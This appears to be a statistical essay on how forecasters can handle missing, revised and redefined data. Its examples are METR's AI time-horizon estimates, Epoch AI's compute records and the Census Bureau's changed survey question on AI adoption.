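METR's chart plots models by release date, so a model released in February and measured in April is missing until April and then appears at its February date. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates only determine where each point goes and play no part in estimating the horizons. Whether the missing points affect the slope depends on which ones are missing.

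In a constructed example, developers release a strong and a weaker model every four months. Horizons double every four months, and the weaker model always has half the horizon of the strong one.

| Month of release | Strong model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 4 | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 8 | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| 12 | 32 hours | 16 hours |

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all eight horizons gives the correct doubling time of 4 months. The estimate falls to 3.6 months if the weaker model from month 12 is missing, and rises to 4.5 months if the stronger one is missing instead. Horizons in the example grow by a factor of 8 over a year, but the two incorrect trends give factors of 10 and 6.3.

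If models are missing at random, the two errors in the slope cancel out on average, so the line isn't biased, though it is less certain because it rests on fewer points. If whether a model is missing depends on its strength, the error always has the same sign, and adding more models with the same gap doesn't remove it.

*How to game the METR plot*, a critical post, claims that METR adds only models it thinks are likely to push the frontier. This is too strong for METR's original set, in which 17 of the 33 models had set a new record, but closer to true for the updated set, in which 11 of 14 had. METR left some of the 33 out of the update because they were far from the frontier when they were released, and others because they were no longer available or needed new software.

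If the trend is meant to describe the frontier, leaving out weak models is harmless as long as the same rule applies to every year. The problem in the example arises because the early months include weaker models and the last month doesn't. A forecaster can avoid this by fitting only models that set a record when they came out. Missing strong models are a more serious problem, because the frontier trend will look slower than it is if METR can't measure the newest models with tasks that are too easy for them.

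METR's study of how much AI speeds up software developers was missing data where the effect was probably largest. METR (2026) reported in February that some developers had refused to take part, or had kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up the work. METR therefore concluded that the true speed-up was likely greater than its raw results.

### Dropping, weighting or modelling the missing models

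The simplest remedy is to leave out the most recent months. In the example of strong and weaker models, leaving out month 12 restores the four-month doubling time whichever model is missing. The forecaster should remove every model released after the cutoff, even those that METR measured quickly, because keeping them would bring the bias back. The forecaster can then use the formula to extend the trend line from the cutoff to the present. For averages across a whole database, the omitted period has to be long enough for obscure models to be added.

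Weighting keeps the recent data. In the compute example, all of the large models are on file but only a third of the small ones, so each small model counts three times:

(5 × 26 + 3 × 5 × 24) / (5 + 3 × 5) = 24.5

This is the right average. The weights come from a separate reporting triangle for each size group, and they are as uncertain as the completeness estimates behind them. If the records for small models were half complete instead of one-third complete, the average would be 24.7. Weighting fails when a group has no records at all, so it can't recover the frontier if METR hasn't measured any of the newest strong models.

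The remaining choice is to estimate each missing model's result from other evidence, such as its scores on tests that other people run sooner. Donahue (2026) compared METR's time horizons for 19 models with a combined score from other benchmarks in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* On 7 April, a month before METR added Mythos, Donahue used the relationship between the two measures to predict that Mythos would have a horizon of about 16 hours.

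Among the 14 models that reason at length before answering, the combined score explained 97.7% of the variation in time horizons. But both measures have risen with almost every new generation of models, so they would fit each other closely even if the score were a poor guide to the differences between models released at the same time. Predicting each model's time horizon using only the models before it would be a harder test.

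The 16-hour estimate also exceeded the longest horizon measured at the time, 12 hours, so Donahue had to extrapolate beyond the data. METR's measurement couldn't settle whether the prediction was right, because METR says its figures become unreliable at 16 hours.

Estimates like Donahue's are most useful for models inside the range that METR can measure well. A forecaster who adds one to a chart should label it as a prediction, replace it on the chart when METR publishes a measurement, and save the prediction to see how far off it was.

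## Handling figures that are revised after publication

METR can revise a model's time horizon after publishing it, and Epoch AI can revise its estimates of training compute. Revisions can raise or lower a figure, so how far to trust a first figure depends on why figures in that series change.

### News and noise

*News or Noise* (Mankiw and Shapiro, 1986) compares two explanations for revisions to US gross national product. Let F be the first figure and R the revised one.

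- News: R = F + n, where n is unrelated to F
- Noise: F = R + e, where e is unrelated to R

If revisions are news, the agency's first figure was an *efficient* estimate, meaning the best one possible from what the agency knew when it published. The revision n reflects information that arrived later, and nobody could have predicted it from F.

If revisions are noise, the first figure was the revised value plus an error. For example, the agency's early sample may by chance have included too many growing firms. An unusually high first figure probably contains a positive error, so the revision will tend to bring it down.

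The test is a regression of the revision on the first figure:

R − F = a + b × F + residual

If revisions are news, a and b are both zero. If they are noise, b equals −Var(e)/Var(F).

In a constructed example, true growth averages 2% a year with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the first figures contain errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The variance of the first figures is therefore 4 + 1 = 5, and b is −1/5, or −0.2. If this year's first figure is 6%, which is 4 points above average, the best estimate of true growth is 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 5.2%. If the revisions were news instead, the best estimate would be 6%.

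In general, the forecaster gives the first figure a weight of 1 + b and puts the rest on the average, or on the trend if the series is growing. When revisions are news, the forecast is still uncertain, because the figure will be revised in a direction nobody can predict.

Mankiw and Shapiro concluded that revisions to gross national product were news, meaning that they reflected new information and could not be predicted from the first release. Two years earlier, with David Runkle, they had found that first announcements of the US money supply contained noise, or measurement error, which can make revisions predictable. *Data Revisions Are Not Well Behaved* (Aruoba, 2008) found that revisions to major US series did not average zero and were partly predictable. Because these results vary by series, forecasters have to test whether each series has predictable revisions.

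Testing a nowcast requires the figures as first published, which publishers often overwrite. Croushore and Stark (2001) reconstructed these for the US economy in *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*. Their files show the data as a forecaster would have seen them in the middle of each quarter since late 1965. No record this long exists for AI, although METR's public repository holds the results from both its 2025 and January 2026 task sets.

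A small error in a level can cause a large error in growth, because growth is the difference between levels. On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of the jobs added in May from 144,000 to 19,000, and in June from 147,000 to 14,000. It attributed the change to late replies from employers and recalculated seasonal adjustments. The 258,000 jobs removed were less than 0.2% of the roughly 160 million jobs in the country, but 89% of the growth previously reported for those two months. A single revision isn't enough to tell whether a series contains news or noise, because the regression needs many pairs of first and revised figures.

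### METR's change of tasks in January 2026

In January 2026, METR replaced its Time Horizon 1 task set with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the new tasks the two programs gave similar time horizons, such as 116 and 119 minutes for OpenAI's o3, so the software explains little of the change in the estimates.

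METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had a Time Horizon 1 figure. Its table of changes gives both figures for seven of them:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
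| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

Regressing the logarithm of the ratio of new to old horizons on the logarithm of the old horizon gives a slope of 0.26, with a standard error of 0.07. Neither pure news nor pure noise produces a positive slope. The positive slope means that the old horizons were too close together. In the revision, horizons above about an hour went up and those below it went down.

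Economists usually run this test on growth rates, which have no strong trend. Horizons do have one, so in METR's data a long horizon is mostly a sign of a recent model, and the slope shows how the revision changed the trend. If each logarithm is stretched by 26%, growth is 26% faster and the doubling time is shorter by the same factor:

165 days / 1.26 = 131 days

METR published a new doubling time for models since 2023 and describes progress under the new estimates as 20% more rapid. That 20% is the reduction in the doubling time, while the growth rate rose by about 26%.

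Seven models are too few to support so close a match. Without the two versions of GPT-4, the slope falls to 0.03 with a standard error of 0.14. The horizons of the other five models rose by 23% on average, and the longer ones did not rise more than the shorter ones. The seven points form two clusters, an early one that fell by about half and a recent one that rose by about a fifth.

The revisions also aren't independent. METR kept 155 of its 170 old tasks, and the same task changes affected every model. A standard error of 0.07 is too small because it is calculated as if the seven models were separate evidence.

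Nguyen and Fithian find that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Both versions of GPT-4 have horizons in that range, where slight differences in success rate can change the estimate a lot. GPT-4's fall from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes may therefore reflect only a small difference in measured ability.

Other evidence suggests that the steeper trend doesn't come from the GPT-4 versions alone. METR also fitted a trend to models released since 2024, a group that excludes both GPT-4 versions, and its doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. GPT-4o, released in 2024, dropped from 9.2 minutes on the old tasks and software to about 5 minutes on the new ones. Adding GPT-4o to the regression gives a slope of 0.27.

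METR notes that the new doubling time lies inside the old estimate's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval describes how much the estimate might vary if every task were replaced. Most of the tasks stayed, so chance alone should have moved the estimate by less than the interval suggests. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. If so, part of the revision reflects a change in what the estimate measures.

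METR had measured the same models again, so the revision supports a higher estimate of how fast horizons had been growing all along, but not a claim that growth sped up in January. A forecaster who had used 165 days should have updated that number. Some readers nevertheless took the revision as evidence of accelerating progress. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a forum discussion, includes the view that the main news for people following AI was that METR's estimates of progress had become a lot faster.

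The doubling time for the whole series stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and joined them to the new figures for later models. If the earliest models' figures would also have fallen on the new tasks, the whole series would show faster growth too.

### The March 2026 correction

For each AI model, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

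chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length t at which the chance of success is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours when β is 1 and 1.2 hours when β is 0.6.

Until March 2026, METR's fitting also penalised large values of β, the slope of the fitted curve. Such a penalty, called *regularisation*, is used to stop a statistical model from fitting extreme values to thin data, but METR's made every curve too shallow. The strongest models succeed at most tasks in the set, so their 50% point lies near the longest tasks, and a shallower curve puts that point at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. The correction lowered METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from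 about 14.5 hours to 12.

The January revision made the trend steeper, and the March revision made it slightly flatter. Anyone who copied a figure for Opus 4.6 in February and one for a later model in April had numbers from different methods.

METR also listed what else could move its results:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizons of recent models |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
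| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Excluding publicly available tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in human task times | Perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |
| More complex statistical models | Unclear |

METR's published intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its other choices generally give estimates within those intervals, which are very wide.

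A model's estimated time horizon depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. A few failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which moved the 50% point to longer tasks. In tests on task families left out of the fit, a version of the curve with the same slope for every model predicted best.

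Human task times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of its own guesses fall within a factor of 4. METR has probably overestimated the times of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Capping every task at 8 hours lowers those horizons by 10–15%.

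Most of METR's alternatives lower the newest 50% horizons, so their first figures are probably not efficient in Mankiw and Shapiro's sense. A forecaster could mark them down, but another correction would raise them. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and people who failed would presumably have needed longer. ErnestScribbler found in November 2026 that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. Combining this with METR's tentative 30% reduction gives between 0.90 and 1.03 times the original figure. Both corrections concern human times and may overlap, but their opposite signs are a good reason to widen the interval around a new figure without moving its centre.

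ErnestScribbler kept the tasks, changed the assumptions about human times, and found that doubling times move by less than 10%. METR changed the tasks, and its doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days, or about 21%. Both results can hold because an error in human times that affects all tasks alike moves every horizon by the same factor and leaves the slope intact, whereas new tasks can affect weak and strong models differently. ErnestScribbler also notes that the doubling time could be wrong if METR assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, which the public data can't test.

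Errors in the level still affect estimated dates. ErnestScribbler's worst case is an error of a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that error moves the estimated date on which horizons reach any given length by about five months.

A stable doubling time also doesn't determine future growth. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The models fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ widely. Revising old figures more carefully won't show which model is right, so a forecast should average over several models or state which one it assumes.

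### The longer tasks of November 2026

In November 2026, METR published results from a harder set of tasks because its January set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks take people far longer than the original ones and that some are more open-ended. It also reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Kinniment and colleagues write that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly.

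Combining time horizons measured on the old and new tasks can give a false growth rate. Opus 4.6, released in February, has a horizon of 12 hours on the January tasks. If a model released seven months later had a horizon of 24 hours on the new tasks, the doubling time would appear to be seven months, much longer than the 131 days of January's trend. The difference could mean that progress slowed, that the new tasks are harder than old ones that take humans the same time, or that the 12-hour estimate was too high. Measuring Opus 4.6 on the new tasks would show how much the change of tasks contributes.

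Doubling times from different updates are just as hard to compare. If the new tasks gave a doubling time of 100 days, it would look like an acceleration next to January's 131 days for models since 2023, but like a slowdown next to January's 89 days for models since 2024. The two January estimates differ only in their starting years, and a new set of tasks adds a second difference. A forecast made in December 2026 should take both its level and its doubling time from the November results, because they include much longer tasks.

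The continued growth is clearest in work whose results can be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but such ratings don't yet give a growth rate.

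### Error bands on training compute

Epoch AI revises its estimates of training compute when its staff find better evidence or a developer discloses the real number. The error bands for its "Confident", "Likely" and "Speculative" ratings help a forecaster decide how much weight to give a first estimate.

If the errors are noise, an estimate far above the trend is probably too high, and the width of its uncertainty band indicates how far to move it back toward the trend. In a constructed example, Epoch AI estimates that a new model used 10 times the compute the trend predicts. Models' true compute varies around the trend with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3), and each band contains the true value 90% of the time.

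| Rating | Error band | Weight on the estimate | Best guess, relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 75% | 5.6 times |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 40% | 2.5 times |
| Speculative | Factor of 30 | 24% | 1.7 times |

The weight is the variance among real models divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance, with both computed on logarithms. This is the same calculation that lowered the growth figure from 6% to 5.2%, but with the trend in place of the average.

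Pulling an above-trend compute estimate back toward the trend would make it too low if Epoch AI's staff had already allowed for what a typical model uses. Their estimate would then count as news and deserve full weight. A forecaster could test this with saved copies of the database by collecting models whose compute estimate changed, measuring how far each first estimate was from the trend, and regressing the change on that distance. A slope near zero would favour leaving new estimates unadjusted.

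Error bands matter most over short periods. Suppose frontier compute grows fourfold a year, and a forecaster measures that growth from two "Confident" estimates a year apart. If their errors are independent, the 90% range for measured growth runs from 0.85 to 19 times. A trend fitted through many models averages out much of that error, unless the estimates share a mistaken assumption, such as one about how efficiently a developer uses its chips.

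Weighting the estimates by confidence level retains recent models that a "Confident"-only filter would drop. Under the same assumptions, a "Likely" estimate should count about half as much in the fit as a "Confident" one, and a "Speculative" estimate about a third as much.

### Using revised figures in a forecast

All the figures in a fit should come from the same vintage. On METR's old tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 138 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 122, a 13% lead for GPT-5. METR's January table has a new figure for GPT-5, 214 minutes, but none for Sonnet 4.5, so a chart that uses the latest figure for each model shows GPT-5 ahead by 75%. Most of that gap comes from the change in method, since moving to the new software raised Sonnet 4.5 to 164 minutes even on the old tasks.

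A forecaster should save the whole file on one date and record the task set and the version of the analysis with every value. When the newest method covers too few models, fitting the older vintage separately is safer than using its values to fill the gaps. The difference between the two fits also gives a rough idea of how much the method matters.

**Compare figures of equal age.** The payroll report of August 2025 shows why this matters for data that mature on a schedule.

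| Month in 2025 | Jobs added, first figure | Jobs added, as of 1 August |
|---|---|---|
| May | 139,000 | 19,000 |
| June | 147,000 | 14,000 |
| July | 73,000 | 73,000 |

The first figures published for each month show hiring falling by half from June to July, but in the August vintage it seems to have grown fivefold. That vintage compares a June figure the bureau had already revised with a new July figure. In September, the bureau revised June again, to a loss of 13,000 jobs.

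A column of first figures draws on several vintages, but every entry has had the same time to be revised. Koenig, Dolmas and Piger (2003), in *The Use and Abuse of Real-Time Data in Economic Forecasting*, recommend building forecasting equations from data as they stood at each date. Their forecasts of US output were clearly more accurate than ones based only on the latest vintage. The approach works when the publisher uses a steady method. METR revises at irregular intervals and changes the estimates for many models at once, so a single vintage is the better choice for time horizons.

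**Carry the uncertainty forward.** A forecast inherits the uncertainty in its starting level and in its growth rate. METR's error bars for a single model are typically a factor of 2 either way, or one doubling. Its January interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. If the two errors are independent, they combine as follows:

| Forecast horizon | Error from the level | Error from the growth rate | Combined |
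|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Factor of 2 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 2.2 |
| 2 years | Factor of 2 | Factor of 2.2 | Factor of 2.9 |
| 3 years | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3.3 | Factor of 4.0 |

The real range is wider than the one in the table. A last point that is too high raises both the estimated level and the slope, so their errors tend to add. The table also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of curve and from any change in the trend itself.

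Cotra's forecast, made in January 2026, shows how easy it is to leave this uncertainty out. Its range from the 20th to the 80th percentile for the end of the year was about 15 to 40 hours, a factor of 2.7. At the time, METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5, the top model in the series, was 110 to 1,268 minutes. If that interval is roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, its 20th and 80th percentiles are a factor of 2.9 apart. A trend through several models estimates the level more precisely than one measurement does, but METR tests them all on the same tasks, so much of the error remains. Uncertainty about horizons in January was by itself nearly enough to produce a range as wide as the one Cotra gave for December.

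## Dealing with changed definitions and late-added records

A publisher can break a series by changing what it counts, even if it revises no published values. The US Census Bureau did this with its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. On 17 November 2025 the Bureau widened the question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use "in any of its business functions", and the reported rate rose from about 10% to 17%.

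The Census Bureau deliberately kept the old wording narrow to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. Interviews then showed that many respondents misunderstood it. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's explanation. Some respondents did not think of their business as producing goods or services, so they assumed the question didn't apply to them. Others answered no, then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management, or using AI features in their ordinary software.

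The Census Bureau began a new series and did not revise the old answers. Ramp publishes a rival index of AI adoption based on business spending, and its lead economist supports the change. A Census economist he spoke to had opposed it because the Bureau would have to start again and could no longer track growth since 2023. The old answers still show how fast AI use in production grew up to September 2025, so Ramp goes too far in calling them essentially worthless. But a forecaster who wants a continuous series from 2023 to today has to link the old and new data themselves.

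### Joining the two series without an overlap

The ideal join uses a period when both versions were running, as METR had when it measured the same models on its old and new tasks. The Census data have no such period, and a government shutdown also stopped the survey between the two versions. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) lists three missing rounds between 6 October and 16 November 2025.

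A forecaster can still estimate what the old question would have shown in late November:

1. Find the last old value. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that the rate grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025. Together those figures imply a rise from 5.7% to 9.6%.
2. Measure the gap. The last round with the old wording closed on 5 October and the first with the new wording on 30 November, eight weeks later.
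3. Carry the old trend across the gap: 9.6 + 3.9 × 8/52 = 10.2%.
4. Divide the first new value, 17.3%, by that figure. The ratio is 1.7.

Counting weeks from the period one round describes to the collection date of the other can cause an error in step 2. Each round asks about the two weeks before it opens, so the last old round describes AI use up to 21 September. Counting from there to 30 November, when the new answers came in, makes this mistake and gives ten weeks and a carried-forward value of 10.4%.

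The ratio changes little under other reasonable assumptions. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* fits two straight lines to the old series and finds that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024. But Allen notes that growth slowed in the second quarter of 2025.

| Assumption about the old series | Estimate for late November | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
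| No growth after September | 9.6% | 1.80 |
| 3.9 points a year | 10.2% | 1.69 |
| 4.4 points a year | 10.3% | 1.68 |
| 68% a year | 10.4% | 1.66 |
| 3.9 points a year, starting from a rounded 10% | 10.6% | 1.63 |

Eight weeks is too short for the choice of trend to matter much. If the shutdown had lasted a year, the estimates would have ranged from 9.6% to about 17%, and the join would have been nearly useless.

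On the day the new wording took effect, the Bureau also added a supplement with questions about AI in 15 business functions, which ran until 8 February 2026. Such questions can remind people of uses they had forgotten. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates every round, shows the national rate falling from 18.9% to 17.5% in the first round after the supplement ended. No other fall under that wording exceeded 0.3 points. The supplement may have been adding a point or so, in which case the ratio for the wording alone is nearer 1.6. Or the businesses in that round may include fewer AI users, since the same group had given the 17.3% in November.

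### Multiplying or adding

A forecaster who multiplies every old value by 1.7 assumes that the new question always gives a rate 70% higher than the old one. The forecaster could just as easily assume that the new rate is always 7.1 points higher. The two assumptions give the same result for November 2025 but different results for earlier dates. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, puts the old rate at 4.6% at the start of 2024. Multiplying converts that to 7.8% on the new scale, while adding gives 11.7%.

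The choice also determines whether adoption appears to be speeding up. Under the new wording, the rate rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in the 46 weeks to early October 2026.

| | Old question, year to September 2025 | New question, November 2025 to October 2026, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in points | 3.9 | 8.3 |
| Growth in percent | 68% | 49% |

If the ratio between the old and new measures is constant, percentage growth rates are comparable across the change, and growth has slowed. If the gap between them is constant, changes in percentage points are comparable, and growth has doubled. One join isn't enough to tell which is right, so any claim from a spliced line that business adoption accelerated or slowed in 2026 depends mostly on which one was assumed.

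The industries offer some evidence because they started from different levels. The jump between the two series was 47% (10.6 points) in professional services and 159% (7.5 points) in manufacturing. The table derives the levels from those figures and tests two national rules on them, the raw ratio of 1.8 (17.3% over 9.6%) and the raw gap of 7.7 points.

| Industry | Old question | New question | Predicted by the ratio | Predicted by the gap |
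|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 4.7% | 12.2% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Professional services | 22.6% | 33.2% | 40.6% | 30.3% |

Applying the ratio gives an estimate 30% too low for manufacturing and 22% too high for professional services. This makes sense given the old question. A law firm or consultancy that uses AI probably uses it in the service it sells, so it could say yes to both questions, whereas a factory may use AI only in its office. Applying the gap gives smaller errors for both industries, though two industries are little evidence. Goldschlag reports standard errors of about 1 to 3 points for industry estimates, and an error of one point in manufacturing's 4.7% would move its ratio from 2.6 to 2.1 or 3.3.

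The ratio differs by industry, so the national ratio can't stay constant. It is an average weighted towards the industries with the most AI users, and those weights shift as AI use grows faster in some industries than others. The old rate rose by 127% in finance in its last year, against 68% nationally. Firm size has the same effect. Allen finds that adoption was similar across the three smallest size groups on the old question but is more strongly linked to size on the new one. A spliced series should therefore be built industry by industry, and it is least reliable for 2023 and early 2024, when the mix of users differed most from that of November 2025.

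Borrowing a ratio from another survey is worse. In the EU, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) applies this ratio to the old US rate, which predicts 34% for early 2025 and 45% for October. The new US question found 17%. The gap is partly because the European survey names eight technologies, while the Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples, so the borrowed ratio also reflects wording differences other than the one it was meant to correct.

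### Separate series, a step in the model, or a parallel run

The safest approach is to keep the two series separate. This loses little when estimating the present, because the new question had produced 24 rounds by October 2026, plenty to estimate a level and a trend. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts the data this way, with a gap between two sets of lines and a label warning that they aren't comparable. The old series is still useful for questions about its own period, such as when growth picked up.

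Forecasters who need a longer history can put the change into the model as a *step term*:

log y(t) = a + b × t + c × S(t)

Here y(t) is the reported rate, b is the growth rate, and S(t) is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The ratio between the rates from the two questions is e^c. Without the logarithm, c is the gap in points. The model uses every round, not only the two on either side of the break, and gives an interval for the jump. But c includes the effect of everything that happened at the break, including the supplement. The trend must also be right. A single straight line through the whole old series would miss the steepening in 2024 and end roughly 0.8 points below the actual data, and the model would count that shortfall as part of the jump.

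Between 15 January and 3 March 2020, China's health authorities issued seven versions of the COVID-19 case definition, and the early changes widened it to include milder cases and people with no known link to Wuhan. *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve and transmission parameters in mainland China* (Tsang et al., 2020) assumes that infections grew and then declined exponentially, and lets the share of infections detected jump when the definition changed.

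| Change of definition | Increase in the share of infections detected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 to 2 | 7.1 times | 4.8 to 10.9 |
| Version 2 to 4 | 2.8 times | 1.9 to 4.2 |
| Version 4 to 5 | 4.2 times | 2.6 to 7.3 |

The factors in the first two rows multiply to about 20, and version 4 came out 12 days after version 1, so reported cases would have doubled about every 2.8 days even if infections had been flat. According to the paper, ignoring the changes biases estimates of the growth rate, the doubling time and the reproduction number. It also estimates that if version 5 had applied throughout, with enough testing, China would have confirmed 232,000 cases by 20 February (interval 161,000 to 359,000), compared with the 55,508 reported.

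Those intervals are wide despite the huge jumps because growth was also fast. A step is easiest to detect against a slow, smooth trend, such as that of business AI adoption. Counts of AI incidents don't follow such a trend, so a modest change to an incident database's inclusion rule could be mistaken for a real rise.

In a *parallel run*, the publisher avoids the problem by asking the old and new questions in the same rounds for a while, each to a random half of the sample. The Census survey gets about 20,000 responses a round, so each half would have about 10,000. If the halves are treated as simple random samples, one round would measure a ratio of 1.7 to within about 0.12 either way. Six rounds, enough to reach every business in the sample once, would cut that to 0.05 and begin to give usable ratios for single industries. Only the publisher can do this, and it has to start before it drops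 the old question.

### The question changes again

The Bureau reworded the question a second time within a year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Since 19 October, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the term used to be artificial intelligence. The Bureau also replaced general examples, such as machine learning and voice recognition, with specific uses, such as forecasting, pricing and customer service.

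This time no rounds are missing, so the join is easier to check. The rate had been rising by about half a point a round since July. Extending that trend gives 25.1% and 25.6% for the first two rounds with the new wording, and the reported figures were 24.2% and 25.0%. With around 20,000 responses, each figure has a standard error of about 0.3 points before allowing for weighting. The new wording may have lowered the reported rate slightly, but two rounds aren't enough to establish that, and a correction this small isn't worth making yet.

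The "do not know" answers changed more. They were about 10–11% of responses at the end of 2025, and IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) puts them at 13.9% after the renaming, while noting that nobody has established a link. The Bureau includes these answers in the total when it calculates the adoption rate, so the rate falls if a business that would have said yes is now unsure what the question means, even though nothing in the business has changed. Dividing yes answers by yes plus no answers gives a useful second series. It assumes that the unsure businesses use AI as often as the rest, which is doubtful, but a fall in the official rate that does not appear in the second series probably comes from the wording.

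### Rules that take years to apply

Even an unchanged inclusion rule can produce a false trend if records need time to satisfy it. Epoch AI's "notable" label is one such rule. A model can qualify through citations, training cost, more than a million monthly users, the best performance on a recognised benchmark, historical importance, or the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

Epoch AI also changed its citation threshold. Its guide from early 2024 set the threshold at 1,000 citations and had no cost criterion, while its current page sets it at 5,000. The increase does not appear in any of the three entries in Epoch AI's changelog, which run from June 2024 to July 2025, so a forecaster would have to date it from saved copies.

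A constructed example shows how the two thresholds affect a flat series. Each year, developers release ten models that are later cited. Two collect 5,000 citations each per year, three collect 2,500 and five collect 1,000. At the end of 2026, an analyst counts the models over each threshold, treating them all as mid-year releases.

| Release year | Over 1,000 citations | Over 5,000 citations |
|---|---|---|
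| 2021 | 10 | 10 |
| 2022 | 10 | 5 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 |
| 2026 | 5 | 0 |

The higher threshold turns a flat series into a long decline, while the lower one changes only the last year. Someone who compared an older copy of the list with a newer one might conclude that few important models were still being released, when Epoch AI had only raised the threshold for inclusion.

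When a model earns the label after its release, the lag resembles a reporting delay. A reporting triangle can handle it if the forecaster uses the date the model earned the label instead of the date it entered the database. But the delays run to years, and any triangle that mixes the two thresholds is wrong. A better fix is a rule that gives every model the same amount of time to qualify, such as one based on citations in the first 12 months after release. This requires saved citation counts. Epoch AI's 2024 guide describes a script that refreshed the counts on the first of each month, so monthly copies would be enough.

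Benchmark records also become more complete over time. A benchmark can count as recognised if, for example, it has 100 citations or ten submissions from at least three research groups. A model's lead on a new benchmark may therefore not count until the benchmark is recognised.

The cost criterion has the opposite effect. Its threshold is the higher of $1 million (in 2023 dollars) and 1% of the record training cost, so the $1 million minimum applies until the record passes $100 million. A $3 million model would qualify if the record were $200 million, which sets the threshold at $2 million, but not if it were $1 billion, which sets it at $10 million. Even if developers released the same number of $3 million models every year, the number that qualified on cost would drop to zero as the record rose. A forecaster who wants to know how many costly models appear each year should choose a fixed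 amount and count from the cost column, though few models have a figure there. The currency year also matters, because the 2024 guide recorded costs in 2020 dollars, in which today's $1 million minimum is about $850,000.

Labels inside a record can change meaning in the same way. Under the 2024 guide, a compute estimate was "Confident" if the developer or another relevant source had reported all of its inputs. In June 2024, Epoch AI redefined the rating in terms of a 90% interval. An analysis that keeps only "Confident" models may apply different standards to older and newer entries, unless staff re-rated the older ones.

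### Records chosen in hindsight

Late additions usually improve a database, but some make it worse, depending on why someone added them. Finance researchers found this with hedge funds, which choose whether to report to commercial databases. A manager often runs a new fund privately for a year or so. If it does well, the manager lists it to attract investors, and the database adds the fund's earlier returns along with the new ones. Managers whose funds did badly never list them, so successful funds are overrepresented in the database's historical returns.

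Fung and Hsieh (2000), in *Performance Characteristics of Hedge Funds and Commodity Funds*, measured this "instant history" bias by discarding each fund's first 12 months in the database, which lowered the average annual return by 1.4 percentage points.

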